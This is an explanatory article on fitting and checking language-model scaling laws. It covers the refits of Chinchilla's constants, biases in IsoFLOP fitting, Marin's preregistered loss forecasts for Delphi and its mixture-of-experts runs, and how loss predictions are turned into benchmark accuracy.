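Researchers can fit the same formula to the same training runs and still get different laws. The fitting program may stop too early, a few unusual runs may skew the fit, or the runs may contain too little information to determine every constant. Readers can't tell from the finished formula whether any of this happened. To check, they need the losses of the individual runs, which many teams don't publish.

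### Chinchilla's constants

Hoffmann and colleagues showed their losses only as coloured dots in a figure. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered 245 of the dots from the PDF of Hoffmann's paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss. The colour scale has 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate only to about 0.01 nats. A blog post with the same title soon reported mistakes in this extraction.

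The Epoch AI team then refitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β using Hoffmann's procedure. It left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were strangely high. The new constants matched the recovered losses much better than the published constants did, and two mistakes explain why.

One problem was rounding. The paper prints β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. For a run on 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data penalty about 13% too large.

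The other mistake was in the fitting, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The program searched for the constants that gave the smallest error, but the team had averaged the error over the runs instead of adding it up. That made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit.

The next table shows the best model size and token count that the formulas give for four sets of constants, at a budget of 10^23 FLOPs. The last row uses the refit by Czech and colleagues.

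| Fit | E | A | B | α | β | Best size | Best token count | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as printed | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.340 | 0.280 | 14.6 billion | 1.14 trillion | 2.005 |
| Hoffmann, unrounded | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 18.1 billion | 0.92 trillion | 1.988 |
| Epoch AI, 240 runs | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 29.4 billion | 0.57 trillion | 2.032 |
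| Czech and colleagues, 217 runs | 1.91 | 511 | 14,121 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 46.2 billion | 0.36 trillion | 2.068 |

The printed constants for Hoffmann's third method imply 78 tokens per parameter. The other two methods give about 20, which is also the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Epoch AI's refit of the third method gives 19, in line with the others.

It isn't settled, though, because the recommended model in the last row is more than 1.5 times as large. When the Epoch AI team put the five discarded runs back, β rose to 0.452, close to the value in the last row, so those runs probably account for much of the difference between the two refits.

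Early stopping also made the original law look far more certain than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how the best model size grows with compute. Epoch AI's team calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and its own estimate of the exponent had a standard error of 0.018. For budgets of 10^26 FLOPs or more, its refit is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

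### Why parabolas miss the minimum

The stopping problem did not affect Hoffmann's IsoFLOP estimate, because fitting a parabola requires no search. But Czech and colleagues found that fitting parabolas gives wrong answers even with noiseless data. They generated losses from formulas they had chosen, fitted parabolas to them, and compared the results with the true optimum.

Part of the error comes from fitting a symmetric parabola to an asymmetric curve. If α is larger than β, the loss rises more steeply towards small models than towards large ones, so the best-fitting parabola reaches its minimum at too large a model size. The size is off by the same factor at every budget, so the fitted exponent is still correct.

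The error grows with the range of sizes in the grid. With Hoffmann's constants, the parabolas underestimated the best token count by 0.3% when the models ranged from half to twice the best size, and by 5.1% when they ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times. For a formula in which α was three times β, the errors were 1.7% and 23%. But a wide grid also makes the curve's dip easier to distinguish from noise, so a suite builder has to balance this error against the effect of noise.

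Builders also have to guess where the minimum will be before they train anything. If they guess wrong, the fitted minimum moves towards the middle of the grid. The shift is larger with narrow grids, because they contain less of the curve around the true minimum. The fitted exponent is still correct if the guess is off by the same factor at every budget, but if the guess gets worse as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too, and the error increases with the length of the extrapolation. In the worst simulation, where α was three times β and the guess drifted until it was off by a factor of three, the extrapolated token count was about 35% too high.

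These simulated errors are smaller than the 60% overestimate that the team found for Llama 3. Llama 3's two exponents are nearly equal, so the shape of the curve can't explain much of that overestimate. In a simulation with Llama 3's exponents and a drifting grid, only 0.2% of the training compute was wasted, compared with 6.5% for the real data. The real grids must have had worse problems than the simulated grids. When the team removed points that lay too far to one side, and whole budgets whose curves hardly bent, the parabolas agreed with a fit of the full formula and the waste almost disappeared. The same cleaning cut the estimated waste for Chinchilla's data from 37.9% to 12.5%.

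All these percentages depend on the full formula being correct. Nobody has trained a second Llama 3 flagship with the other split to see which is better.

The proposed remedy is to fit the full formula by variable projection. Once α and β are fixed, the predicted loss is E plus A and B, each multiplied by a known number, and ordinary least squares finds the best E, A and B exactly. The program then searches for only two constants instead of five. It tries 32 values of each exponent, or 1,024 pairs, and refines the best pair. A search over all five constants with the same number of starting points could try only four values of each.

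The smaller search is also far more stable. In one noise-free example, the fitting error was 350 billion times more sensitive to changes in the steepest direction of the five-constant search than in the flattest, but only about 11 times more sensitive when just the exponents were searched. The flattest directions in the five-constant search were almost entirely changes in A and B, so the program could change them a lot with almost no effect on the fit.

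Czech and colleagues then compared the methods on thousands of noisy simulated datasets with very unequal exponents and a drifting grid. The largest error in the exponent for model size was 716% for parabolas, 44% for Hoffmann's version of the full fit and 34% for variable projection. This stress test had more noise than most real experiments. But parabolas also did worse with equal exponents, a well-centred grid and realistic noise, where their estimates were right on average but had about eight times the variance of the other methods' estimates.

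The team released the 814 IsoFLOP points it used for its real examples. Of these, 258 came from Marin's own logs and 176 from an academic group's checkpoints. The other 380 describe Chinchilla and Llama 3, and researchers had to read at least 256 of those off published figures. The collection includes two versions of the Chinchilla runs, so it has fewer distinct runs than points.

### Which models and checkpoints go into the fit

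*Gemstones*, from the University of Maryland, tests how much such choices can change a fitted scaling law. The team trained 22 models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters, with 3 to 80 layers and 11 widths. Each model trained on 350 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, with a checkpoint saved every 2 billion tokens. The team also trained every model for 100 billion tokens at half the learning rate. For a third set, it took checkpoints from the first 100 billion tokens and trained each a little longer while lowering the learning rate to zero, which is called a cooldown.

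The team then estimated the exponent for the best model size in two ways. They fitted a line to the sizes of the models with the lowest loss for their compute, and they separately fitted the full formula to all the losses.

| Data in the fit | Exponent from the lowest losses | Exponent from the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| All the main checkpoints | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| Only the first 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
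| Only after 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| After a cooldown | 0.597 | 0.699 |

If two developers started from the same model and scaled up to 1,000 times the compute, one using the lowest exponent in the table and the other the highest, their models would differ in size by a factor of more than ten. Even with the two exponents in the first row, where both methods used the same checkpoints, the difference would be about fivefold.

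Not all of this variation is error, since models that have had a cooldown may scale differently from models that haven't. A developer should use the law that matches the planned run. The 0.799 is harder to defend because there are no checkpoints before 120 billion tokens, so the only models available at small budgets are small and heavily overtrained. The best available model at each budget is then usually the largest one trained past 120 billion tokens, and its size rises almost in proportion to compute whatever the true optimum is.

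The lowest-loss method was the team's variation on one of Hoffmann's. It uses only the points that a string pulled tight under all the loss curves would touch. The team introduced it because many of its unusually wide or deep models are not the best at any budget, and reports that it is more reliable than Hoffmann's version for such data. In the table, though, its results change much more than the full formula's do.

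The unusual shapes only partly explain the instability. The team picked five of Hoffmann's models and five *Gemstones* models of similar size and shape, then refitted each law using only its five models. Hoffmann's exponent rose from 0.513 to 0.612, while the *Gemstones* exponent fell from 0.697 to 0.632. Choshen and colleagues had suggested that five models are enough to fit a scaling law.

Readers of most scaling papers can't run tests like these. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 give a fitted law, but only 28 describe the fitting procedure, 19 share analysis code, and 17 provide the scores or checkpoints behind the law. Most of the papers that state their number of data points used fewer than 50.

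Li and colleagues also refitted laws to three sets of runs: the recovered Chinchilla data, the runs of Porian and colleagues, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. For budgets above 10^22 FLOPs, the fitted optimum was below 18 tokens per parameter when they kept only runs with at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. A team that trains close to the ratio it expects, such as the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, may therefore find that ratio whether or not it is right. This fits the warning from Kricheli and colleagues about suites with a narrow range of ratios.

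The fitted constants also depended on where the search started. On the Chinchilla data, a search that began at Hoffmann's published constants ended almost exactly where it started, while a search from 4,500 starting points found different constants that fit better. A researcher who checked the published law by starting only from its own constants would have wrongly confirmed it.

Switching between common measures of fitting error generally changed the law less than the other choices did, but it still changed the recommended sizes. Replacing an exact count of training compute with the approximation 6ND had no visible effect. Using one learning rate for every model instead of tuning it changed the results dramatically, as expected from the effects of poor tuning on Kaplan's law.

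Li and colleagues often describe a refit by how close it comes to Hoffmann's published law, which is a weak standard because that law doesn't fit its own data well. Their experiments are better evidence that these choices matter than that any particular choice is right.

### Why loss forecasts can still be accurate

Developers can reasonably reply that they don't need A or B. They need to know the loss of the next model, and fits with very different constants can agree on that. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, three of the fits to Chinchilla's runs give:

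| Fit | Irreducible loss | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.360 | 0.477 | 2.531 |
| Epoch AI | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| Czech and colleagues | 1.905 | 0.354 | 0.266 | 2.525 |

The fits give different estimates of how much of the loss more data could remove, but the total losses they predict are within 0.006 nats of each other. A higher irreducible loss offsets a lower data penalty, and the runs can't show which combination is right.

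A wrong split between parameters and tokens also raises the loss only slightly, because an IsoFLOP curve is nearly flat around its minimum. Suppose Epoch AI's refit is exactly right, but a developer with 10^23 FLOPs follows Hoffmann's printed constants instead. The developer trains a model half the best size on twice the best number of tokens. The size penalty rises from 0.110 to 0.141, but the data penalty falls from 0.105 to 0.081, so the loss rises by 0.3%, from 2.032 to 2.039.

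A small difference in loss can still represent a lot of compute. In the example, a developer with the right split could have reached the same loss of 2.039 with 16% less compute. Anyone who will serve the model to users also cares whether it has 15 billion parameters or 29 billion. Theorists trying to explain the values of the exponents need the constants themselves, so the flat bottom of the loss curve doesn't help them.

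Because the loss curve is flat near its minimum, choosing the wrong split raises the loss only slightly. But an error in the irreducible loss or the rate of improvement makes a forecast less accurate the further it extrapolates. The three fits that agree within 0.006 nats for the small model differ by 0.08 nats, or about 4%, in the losses they predict at 10^23 FLOPs.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how large this problem can get. They took four published sets of runs, including those of Chinchilla and Llama 3, and fitted each by Hoffmann's standard procedure. They then searched for other constants that matched the losses at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the set, the most pessimistic fit predicted that reaching a target loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic fit predicted.

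The disagreement looks bigger as a ratio of compute than as a difference in loss, because loss falls slowly at this scale. With Epoch AI's constants, increasing compute 14-fold from 10^24 FLOPs lowers the loss by about 0.05 nats. That is still nearly 3% of the loss, more than ten times the error in Marin's forecast for Delphi's largest run. But this is the gap between the most extreme fits that match the data, and a typical forecast should be more accurate.

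Some of the range comes from poor searching. The standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose a search that can't miss good fits. It divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the smallest error that any fit in each box could have, and discards the boxes that can't contain a good fit. A forecaster can then report the whole range of predictions from the remaining fits. But better searching doesn't always narrow the range much. In an artificial example, two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum differed by a factor of 75 in compute.

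*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed Hoffmann's methods and results in various ways and found, more reassuringly, that the advice on how to split compute held up. The two papers are compatible because a rough rule such as 20 tokens per parameter can be good enough over a range of budgets even when nobody can predict the loss at 300 times the compute.

### Changing the formula

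Even a perfect fit will extrapolate badly if the formula has the wrong shape. Hoffmann's formula simply adds the size and data penalties, so a given increase in training data lowers the loss of a small model by exactly as much as that of a large one. In Kaplan's formula, the benefit of more data depends on the model's size. Several recent papers get a similar effect by adding one constant, γ, to Hoffmann's formula:

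L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

If γ is 1, this becomes Hoffmann's formula. *Skaling* (2026) also combines Hoffmann's exponents with Kaplan's link between size and data. Its tests include the runs from Farseer, an earlier proposal for a more flexible law. Fitted to the full grid of runs, the new formula had about a third of the error of Hoffmann's formula for model sizes outside the fitted range, and slightly less than half for token counts outside the range. The two formulas were about equally accurate for the most distant runs.

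The gain was much larger with an L-shaped set of runs, which omits most combinations of model size and token count. Hoffmann's formula then extrapolated very badly to the most distant runs, and the new formula cut the error by about 84%. A second version of the *Skaling* fit cut it by only about 40%, so the result depends on fitting details here too. The new formula looks most useful to a team without the budget for a full grid. But such a team also has the fewest runs to estimate the extra constant, so it should test the formula on a held-out run before relying on it.

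## Forecasting the loss of a larger run

Since fits that match the same small runs can disagree about large ones, a team tests its scaling law on a larger run that it left out of the fit. Marin has set a loss target for four large runs in 2026, one dense model and three mixture-of-experts models. A team makes such a forecast in four steps:

1. It estimates the lowest loss that each small compute budget can reach, usually from the minimum of the IsoFLOP curve.
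2. It fits a curve to these lowest losses.
3. It reads off the curve's value at the large run's compute and publishes the number.
4. It trains the large model and measures its loss on the same test text.

The usual curve is

L(C) = E + A/C^α

where C is training compute and E is the irreducible loss. A and α describe the effect of compute here, so their values differ from those in Hoffmann's formula for model size and data. The new formula follows from the old one. If a team always splits compute in the best way, the size and data penalties shrink at the same rate as compute grows, so they merge into a single term. Its exponent is the product of the two original exponents divided by their sum.

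Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla runs has exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which gives α = 0.178. The whole curve is then

L(C) = 1.817 + 0.215 × (10^23/C)^0.178

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that remains above 1.817.

### How an extrapolation goes wrong

Suppose this curve were exactly right and a team knew only three of its values: 3.195 at 3 × 10^18 FLOPs, 2.731 at 3 × 10^19 and 2.423 at 3 × 10^20. A power law with no constant term matches all three to within about 1.3%. The next table shows what happens when the team extends that power law to larger runs.

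| Compute (FLOPs) | True loss | Plain power law's forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.306 | 2.240 | −2.9% |
| 10^22 | 2.141 | 1.951 | −8.9% |
| 10^23 | 2.032 | 1.699 | −16.4% |

At 10^23 FLOPs, the forecast is lower than any model could reach because it is below the irreducible loss. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* makes the same comparison with real Delphi models that Marin trained further on a mix that included mathematics. It fits both formulas to the mathematics losses of runs from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs and checks their predictions against runs at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs. Readers can also remove the largest budgets from the fit and see the predictions get worse.

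Including the constant fixes the bias but makes the forecast more sensitive to noise. In the example, if the measured loss at the largest of the three small budgets were 0.01 nats too high, the forecast for 10^23 FLOPs would rise from 2.032 to 2.074, an error about four times the measurement error. Using more budgets and more models at each budget reduces this risk because the measurement errors partly cancel.

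### Delphi's forecast

Marin fitted its curve to Delphi's grid, which covers 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, and tested it on the seven larger runs. It measured loss as an average over Paloma, a collection of held-out texts from many sources. Marin reports that its preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the largest run's final loss, "using 300× less compute than the training run itself".

The figure of 300 compares the target's compute with that of the largest single run in the fit. *Meta Models* puts the ratio at 333, using the nominal budgets of 10^23 and 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. *Ambiguous Fits* counts up to 3.64 × 10^20 FLOPs for the fitted runs, which would make the ratio 275. The ratio measures how far Marin extrapolated, but the saving in compute was much smaller because the fit used 81 runs. If the seven grid budgets are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and have equal numbers of runs,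 those runs used about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOPs in total, or about a fifteenth of the target's compute.

Even this leaves out the sweep of 3,737 small runs that Marin used to study seven optimizer settings. It also leaves out the six smaller test runs, which used 3.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, five times as much as the grid. Marin needed this work to test whether the recipe was reliable, but a team that already trusted the recipe could skip most of it.

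The Delphi team's forecasts seem to have been less accurate for the intermediate test runs than for the largest one. *Meta Models* reports that the forecasts missed the seven test runs by 0.0182 nats on average. The 0.2% error at 10^23 FLOPs is only about 0.005 nats, for a loss near 2.3. If both figures refer to the same curve and the same loss, the forecasts missed the other six runs by about 0.02 nats on average, four times as much. Forecasts usually get worse the further they extrapolate, so the 0.2% probably includes some luck. The average error across the seven runs, just under 1%, is a better guide to the method's accuracy across Delphi.

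That is still far better than the alternatives in the paper. A standard Chinchilla fit to the same grid missed the seven runs by 0.149 nats on average, and XGBoost, a general-purpose method that combines many decision trees, missed by 0.128. The Chinchilla fit has to match every run in the grid, including badly undertrained and overtrained models, so a flaw in the formula can distort its forecast for well-proportioned ones. Fitting only the lowest loss at each budget avoids much of this problem.

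Delphi's grid is also one of the four sets of runs for which *Ambiguous Fits* found equally good fits with widely different forecasts. Marin's forecast therefore depended on the team's choice of fitting method as well as on the small runs, and the result at 10^23 FLOPs is one piece of evidence that the choice was good.

### What a small percentage means in compute

Percentage errors in loss make forecasts look better than they are, because most of the loss is irreducible. On the Epoch AI curve, the reducible part is only 11% of the total loss at 10^23 FLOPs, so an error of 0.2% in the total is an error of about 2% in the part that compute can change.

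A more useful measure is how much extra compute would change the loss by the same amount. The slope of L(C) against the natural logarithm of C is −α(L − E), so for a small error ΔL,

Δln C ≈ ΔL / (α(L − E))

The next table applies this rule at 10^23 FLOPs, using the Epoch AI curve in place of Delphi's. On that curve, L − E is 0.215 and α(L − E) is 0.038.

| Error in loss | In nats | Equivalent change in compute |
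|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.004 | 11% |
| 0.35% | 0.007 | 20% |
| 1% | 0.020 | 70% |

These figures change somewhat with other constants. An error of 0.2% corresponds to about 9% of the compute with Hoffmann's printed constants, and about 14% with the refit by Czech and colleagues. The same error in nats also corresponds to a larger share of the compute in larger runs, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute as a model approaches the irreducible loss.

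By this measure, Delphi's headline forecast was very good, because a model trained with 11% more compute than planned would be hard to tell apart from the planned one. The average error over the seven test runs, 0.018 nats, is more noticeable. At 10^22 FLOPs, a model that much worse than its forecast performs like one trained with about a quarter less compute. The Chinchilla fit's average error was 0.149 nats, and a model that much worse than its forecast would perform like one trained with an eighth of the compute.

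The 0.35% row shows the variation between repeat runs that Dey and colleagues estimated for Cerebras-GPT. If Delphi's largest model varied as much, a second run with another seed could easily have missed the forecast by 0.5%, or matched it exactly. Marin trained only one model at 10^23 FLOPs, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.2% error comes from the scaling law and how much from the seed. Larger models may vary less than the ones Dey and colleagues measured. Either way, a forecaster has little reason to aim for much better than 0.2%, because no formula for the average loss can predict the effect of a seed.

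### Three mixture-of-experts forecasts

Marin then moved from dense models to mixtures of experts. The last of its three large runs used more than 20 times as much compute as either of the others.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129B | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 10^23 |
| Snowball, 67B | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 535B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | about 2.7 × 10^24 (planned) |

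Marin launched the 129B run in April 2026 with a preregistered loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The final loss was lower than forecast by less than 1%, according to Hall, which puts it between about 2.23 and 2.252. A lower loss is good for the model, but it counts against the scaling law as much as a loss that is too high by the same amount.

Dial reports that Snowball also finished within 1% of its target and neither run had a sudden jump in its loss. Snowball's result is informative because the model was heavily overtrained, and a law that held only near the compute-optimal ratio could easily have failed there.

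"Within 1%" is a looser standard than Delphi's 0.2%. On the dense curve used above, it allows an error of up to 1.7 times in compute, though the figure may differ for a mixture-of-experts curve. Hall writes of these runs that "we know almost exactly what model we'll be getting", which is fair as a description of the loss. But a developer comparing two recipes would often be looking for a compute difference smaller than 1.7 times.

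Marin trained a ladder of four smaller models for its 535B model. 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that they had 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters and together used about 1% of the final run's compute. The ladder also helped the team find faults, such as abnormal gradients, which led them to add a penalty that keeps the output layer's values from growing too large. In Dial's later tests, the loss of overtrained models diverged without this penalty.

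A ladder of four models gives little information about the size of the forecast's error, because a curve with three constants can pass almost exactly through four points even if its shape is wrong. To judge the error, Marin relied on its experience with the two earlier mixture-of-experts runs. Open Athena published a forecast of the model's Paloma loss, based on runs 300 times smaller.

### Scoring the 535B forecast during training

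Because Marin published the run's results as they came in, other researchers could make their own forecasts during training. On 25 August 2026, *Meta Models* froze a rival forecast made with TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts missing values in a table from the other rows. The forecast used the four ladder runs and the first five measurements from the 535B run, up to 3.84% of training. *Meta Models* also archived the predictions of Marin's official scaling law, which used only the ladder runs.

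By 24 September there were 14 new measurements, the last at 14.6% of training.

| Forecast | Data used | Average error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | Ladder and first five measurements | 0.0216 |
| Marin's official law | Ladder | 0.0576 |
| TabPFN | Ladder | 0.0788 |

TabPFN did better because it was given data from the start of the run. With the ladder alone, it did worse than Marin's law. An error of 0.0576 is about 2.3% of a loss of 2.5, which is larger than the errors Marin reported for the final losses of its earlier runs. Hall had nevertheless written in early September that the run was "lining up with our predictions".

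The forecast of the final loss was not necessarily off by as much, because losses early in training are much harder to predict. In the paper's tests on larger models from another collection of Marin runs, TabPFN's average error was 0.24 nats in the first 5% of training and 0.026 afterwards. The 14 measurements also come from one run, so their forecast errors tend to be in the same direction. For the same reason, the fact that all 14 fell inside TabPFN's 90% interval is weak evidence of good calibration.

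Marin tried to forecast a run's loss before the run started, which is what a developer needs when deciding whether to start it. A forecast that also uses measurements from early in the run can help the developer decide whether to stop it. On Delphi's seven test runs, giving TabPFN the first 20% of each run cut its average error for the rest of training from 0.058 to 0.025 nats, but improved the forecast for only four of the seven. Most of the gain must therefore have come from correcting a few large misses. XGBoost, given the same early data, did slightly better.

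### What changed during the 535B run

A forecast assumes that the large run will follow the same recipe as the small ones. Dial marks five changes on the 535B model's loss curve:

- a new way of moving tokens between the chips that hold the experts
- an update to the data mix
- a second phase of the data mix
- an extension of the context window from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens
- a further extension to about 65,000 tokens

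Some of the changes weaken the test more than others. Marin had announced before the forecast's first outside test that the last fifth of training would be a separate phase, so the team could have allowed for this in its forecast. Changing how tokens move between chips mainly affects speed, but it can also affect the loss, because the original method skipped about 3% of the tokens sent to overloaded experts.

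The update to the data mix is the most serious problem. The forecast depends on how quickly a particular mix lowers the loss on Paloma, and a different mix can raise or lower that loss even if the model and its compute stay the same. For example, Dial warns that Snowball's training loss is not comparable with the 129B model's because Snowball's mix contained more code, which is easier to predict. Snowball's mix also changed during training, but it still finished within 1% of its target, so a change of data doesn't always make a forecast inaccurate.

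Open Athena called its forecast a "lower bound on performance" because the team intended to keep improving the model during the run. Since lower loss means better performance, the forecast is an upper bound on loss. A final loss well below it would be hard to interpret, because the improvements may have worked or the scaling law may have been too pessimistic from the start. Only a loss above the forecast would clearly count against Marin's expectations.

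Even then the cause would be uncertain, because Marin didn't choose its data to minimize the loss on Paloma. Held says the team ran just over 1,000 small experiments and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the proportions of different kinds of text. A mix chosen this way could improve benchmark scores while leaving the Paloma loss unchanged or slightly worse.

Marin could separate these explanations by retraining the four ladder models with every change made to the 535B run, using about 1% of that run's compute. The new ladder would show what the law predicts for the recipe Marin actually used. This would be a weaker test than a preregistered one because the team would already know the large run's loss, but it would show whether the data or the law caused most of any forecast error.

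### What preregistration adds

The main benefit of publishing a forecast before the run is that the forecaster can't choose a fit after seeing the result. A team that already knew the loss of Delphi's largest run could try several formulas, drop the smallest budgets or exclude a few odd runs, and some combination would probably land within 0.2%. That match would be weak evidence for the method, much weaker than the same match from a forecast published beforehand. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 may have been just as good, but outsiders learned of it together with the result.

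Preregistration also records failures, if the team registers every large run. Dial says Marin does this as a rule, and that a forecast is only meaningful if the team has put effort into it and chosen an architecture it expects to scale predictably. The forecasts therefore test Marin's judgment as well as the formula. They are weaker evidence of how well anyone could predict a run with an unfamiliar design, since Marin deliberately avoided such designs.

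A forecast registered as a single number doesn't specify how large an error would count as a failure. *Meta Models* notes that Marin's official law for the 535B run had no interval. The paper's own forecast had one, but the team settled the scoring rules only after the first two measurements had arrived.

Adding an interval by the usual statistical method may not help much. The method assumes that the formula is right and that the errors around it are random, and the first assumption is least reliable in extrapolation. In a simulation on data resembling Pythia's, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found that standard 95% intervals contained all the held-out losses only 61% of the time. If each interval is meant to cover a single loss, some of this shortfall is expected, because several intervals are less likely to all be right than one is. For example, with three independent losses, perfect 95%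 intervals would all contain their losses 86% of the time, still well above 61%.

A forecaster could instead base the interval on past forecast errors. Marin's three finished tests before the 535B model all came within 1% of their forecasts, which suggests an interval of roughly that width for a similar recipe and extrapolation distance. Three results are too few to show how often larger misses occur, and all three runs used about 10^23 FLOPs. The interval is therefore a rough guide for Marin's next run at that scale and less reliable for a run 20 times larger.

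## From loss to benchmark scores

Most people who use a language model want to know whether it can answer exam questions, write working code or solve mathematics problems, not what its loss on Paloma is. Developers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. A model's score on a benchmark is usually its accuracy, the share of questions it gets right.

Accuracy is harder to forecast than loss because a small model can improve a lot before its score moves. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) found that every Delphi model trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs gets between 0.5% and 2% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K right. The largest model, trained with 10^23 FLOPs, gets 25.9%. A curve fitted to the accuracies of all the models up to 10^22 FLOPs still underestimates the largest model's accuracy by 12 percentage points.

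For example, suppose a solution is 100 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Chance of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 0.6% |
| 98% | 0.020 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 37% |

The loss halves between the first two rows, but a test of a few hundred questions would barely show the change. The numbers are only illustrative, because a model can word a real solution in different ways and recover from mistakes.

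Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability. If the probability of the right answer doubles from 2% to 4% while that of a wrong one rises from 3% to 5%, the model still gets the question wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* examines five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traces much of the unpredictability to this dependence on the wrong options. An exact forecast of accuracy would need to predict their probabilities too.

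### Forecasting in two steps

Most forecasters deal with the flat stretch in accuracy by first predicting a continuous measure. A common choice is bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. It falls steadily even while accuracy stays at chance, and it depends less on the tokenizer than loss per token does. The forecaster fits a scaling law to this measure, then converts the predicted value to an accuracy with a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve).

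Take an invented benchmark with four options per question, where guessing scores 25%. Three small runs, at 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOPs, reach 1.43, 1.10 and 0.90 bits per byte. The first step fits a power law with a constant:

B(C) = 0.60 + 0.30 × (10^20/C)^0.222

At 10^23 FLOPs this gives 0.665 bits per byte. The second step uses the sigmoid

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(k(B − B₀)))

where B₀ is the midpoint of the rise and k sets its steepness. With k = 20 and B₀ = 0.70, the forecast for 10^23 FLOPs is 75%. The last column of the table uses a different sigmoid, with k = 10 and B₀ = 0.50.

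| Compute (FLOPs) | Bits per byte | Accuracy, first sigmoid | Accuracy, second sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.43 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 10^19 | 1.10 | 25.0% | 25.2% |
| 10^20 | 0.90 | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| 10^21 | 0.78 | 37.6% | 29.3% |
| 10^22 | 0.708 | 59.5% | 33.3% |
| 10^23 | 0.665 | 75.2% | 37.1% |

The two sigmoids' forecasts for the largest run are 38 points apart, but the three small runs can't show which sigmoid is right. In the range of those runs, the two curves differ by at most 0.2 points, while chance alone moves a score by about 0.4 points even on a test as large as MMLU, which has 14,042 questions.

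The first step has to be accurate too. If the true value at 10^23 FLOPs were 0.685 instead of 0.665, an error of 3%, the first sigmoid would give 68% instead of 75%. The same error at 10^19 FLOPs would barely change the sigmoid's output, because the curve is flat there.

### Delphi's use of outside models

Marin forecast Delphi's scores in this way on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval (a set of programming tasks). The continuous measure is the log-probability of each answer option for MMLU and bits per byte for the other two. The 0.2% error that Marin reports for the largest run applies only to its loss. As the example shows, a small error before the sigmoid can become a large one after it.

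Delphi's accuracies stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs, and the grid used for the fit ends at 3 × 10^20, so the grid can't determine the sigmoid that relates the continuous measure to accuracy. Marin instead fitted the sigmoid to a pool of outside models, many of which score well above chance. The relation between compute and the continuous measure still comes from Delphi's own runs.

This works only if two models with the same bits per byte have about the same accuracy, whoever trained them. An earlier test provides some evidence that they do. Held and colleagues fitted both steps using Marin's 2025 IsoFLOP models and its own 8-billion-parameter model, then checked the second step on OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, which they had left out of the fit. The loss also predicted MMLU accuracy in those families.

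GSM8K and HumanEval are riskier to forecast. A grader may look for the final answer after a particular marker, so a model that solves a problem but hasn't learned the format can score zero. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model had trained on GSM8K's test questions and scored badly for this kind of reason. The outside models also trained on different data, often for far more tokens per parameter than Delphi's models. If their data contained more worked solutions, they could be more accurate than a Delphi model with the same bits per byte, and Marin's forecast would be too optimistic.

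Outside models also can't help predict an ability that none of them has. A team training the world's strongest model would have to extrapolate the sigmoid beyond the range those models cover.

Van Adrichem and colleagues propose using weak models to predict the scores of larger ones. They made GSM8K easier by adjustable amounts. In one version, a stronger model with the worked solution in its context influenced the choice of each token, with a weight H. Even weak Delphi models then solved some problems. The team fitted one formula to accuracy as a function of both compute and H, then evaluated it at H = 0, where the model gets no help. Using only models of up to 10^20 FLOPs, this predicted the largest model's 25.9% accuracy to within 3 points, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores was 13 points too low.

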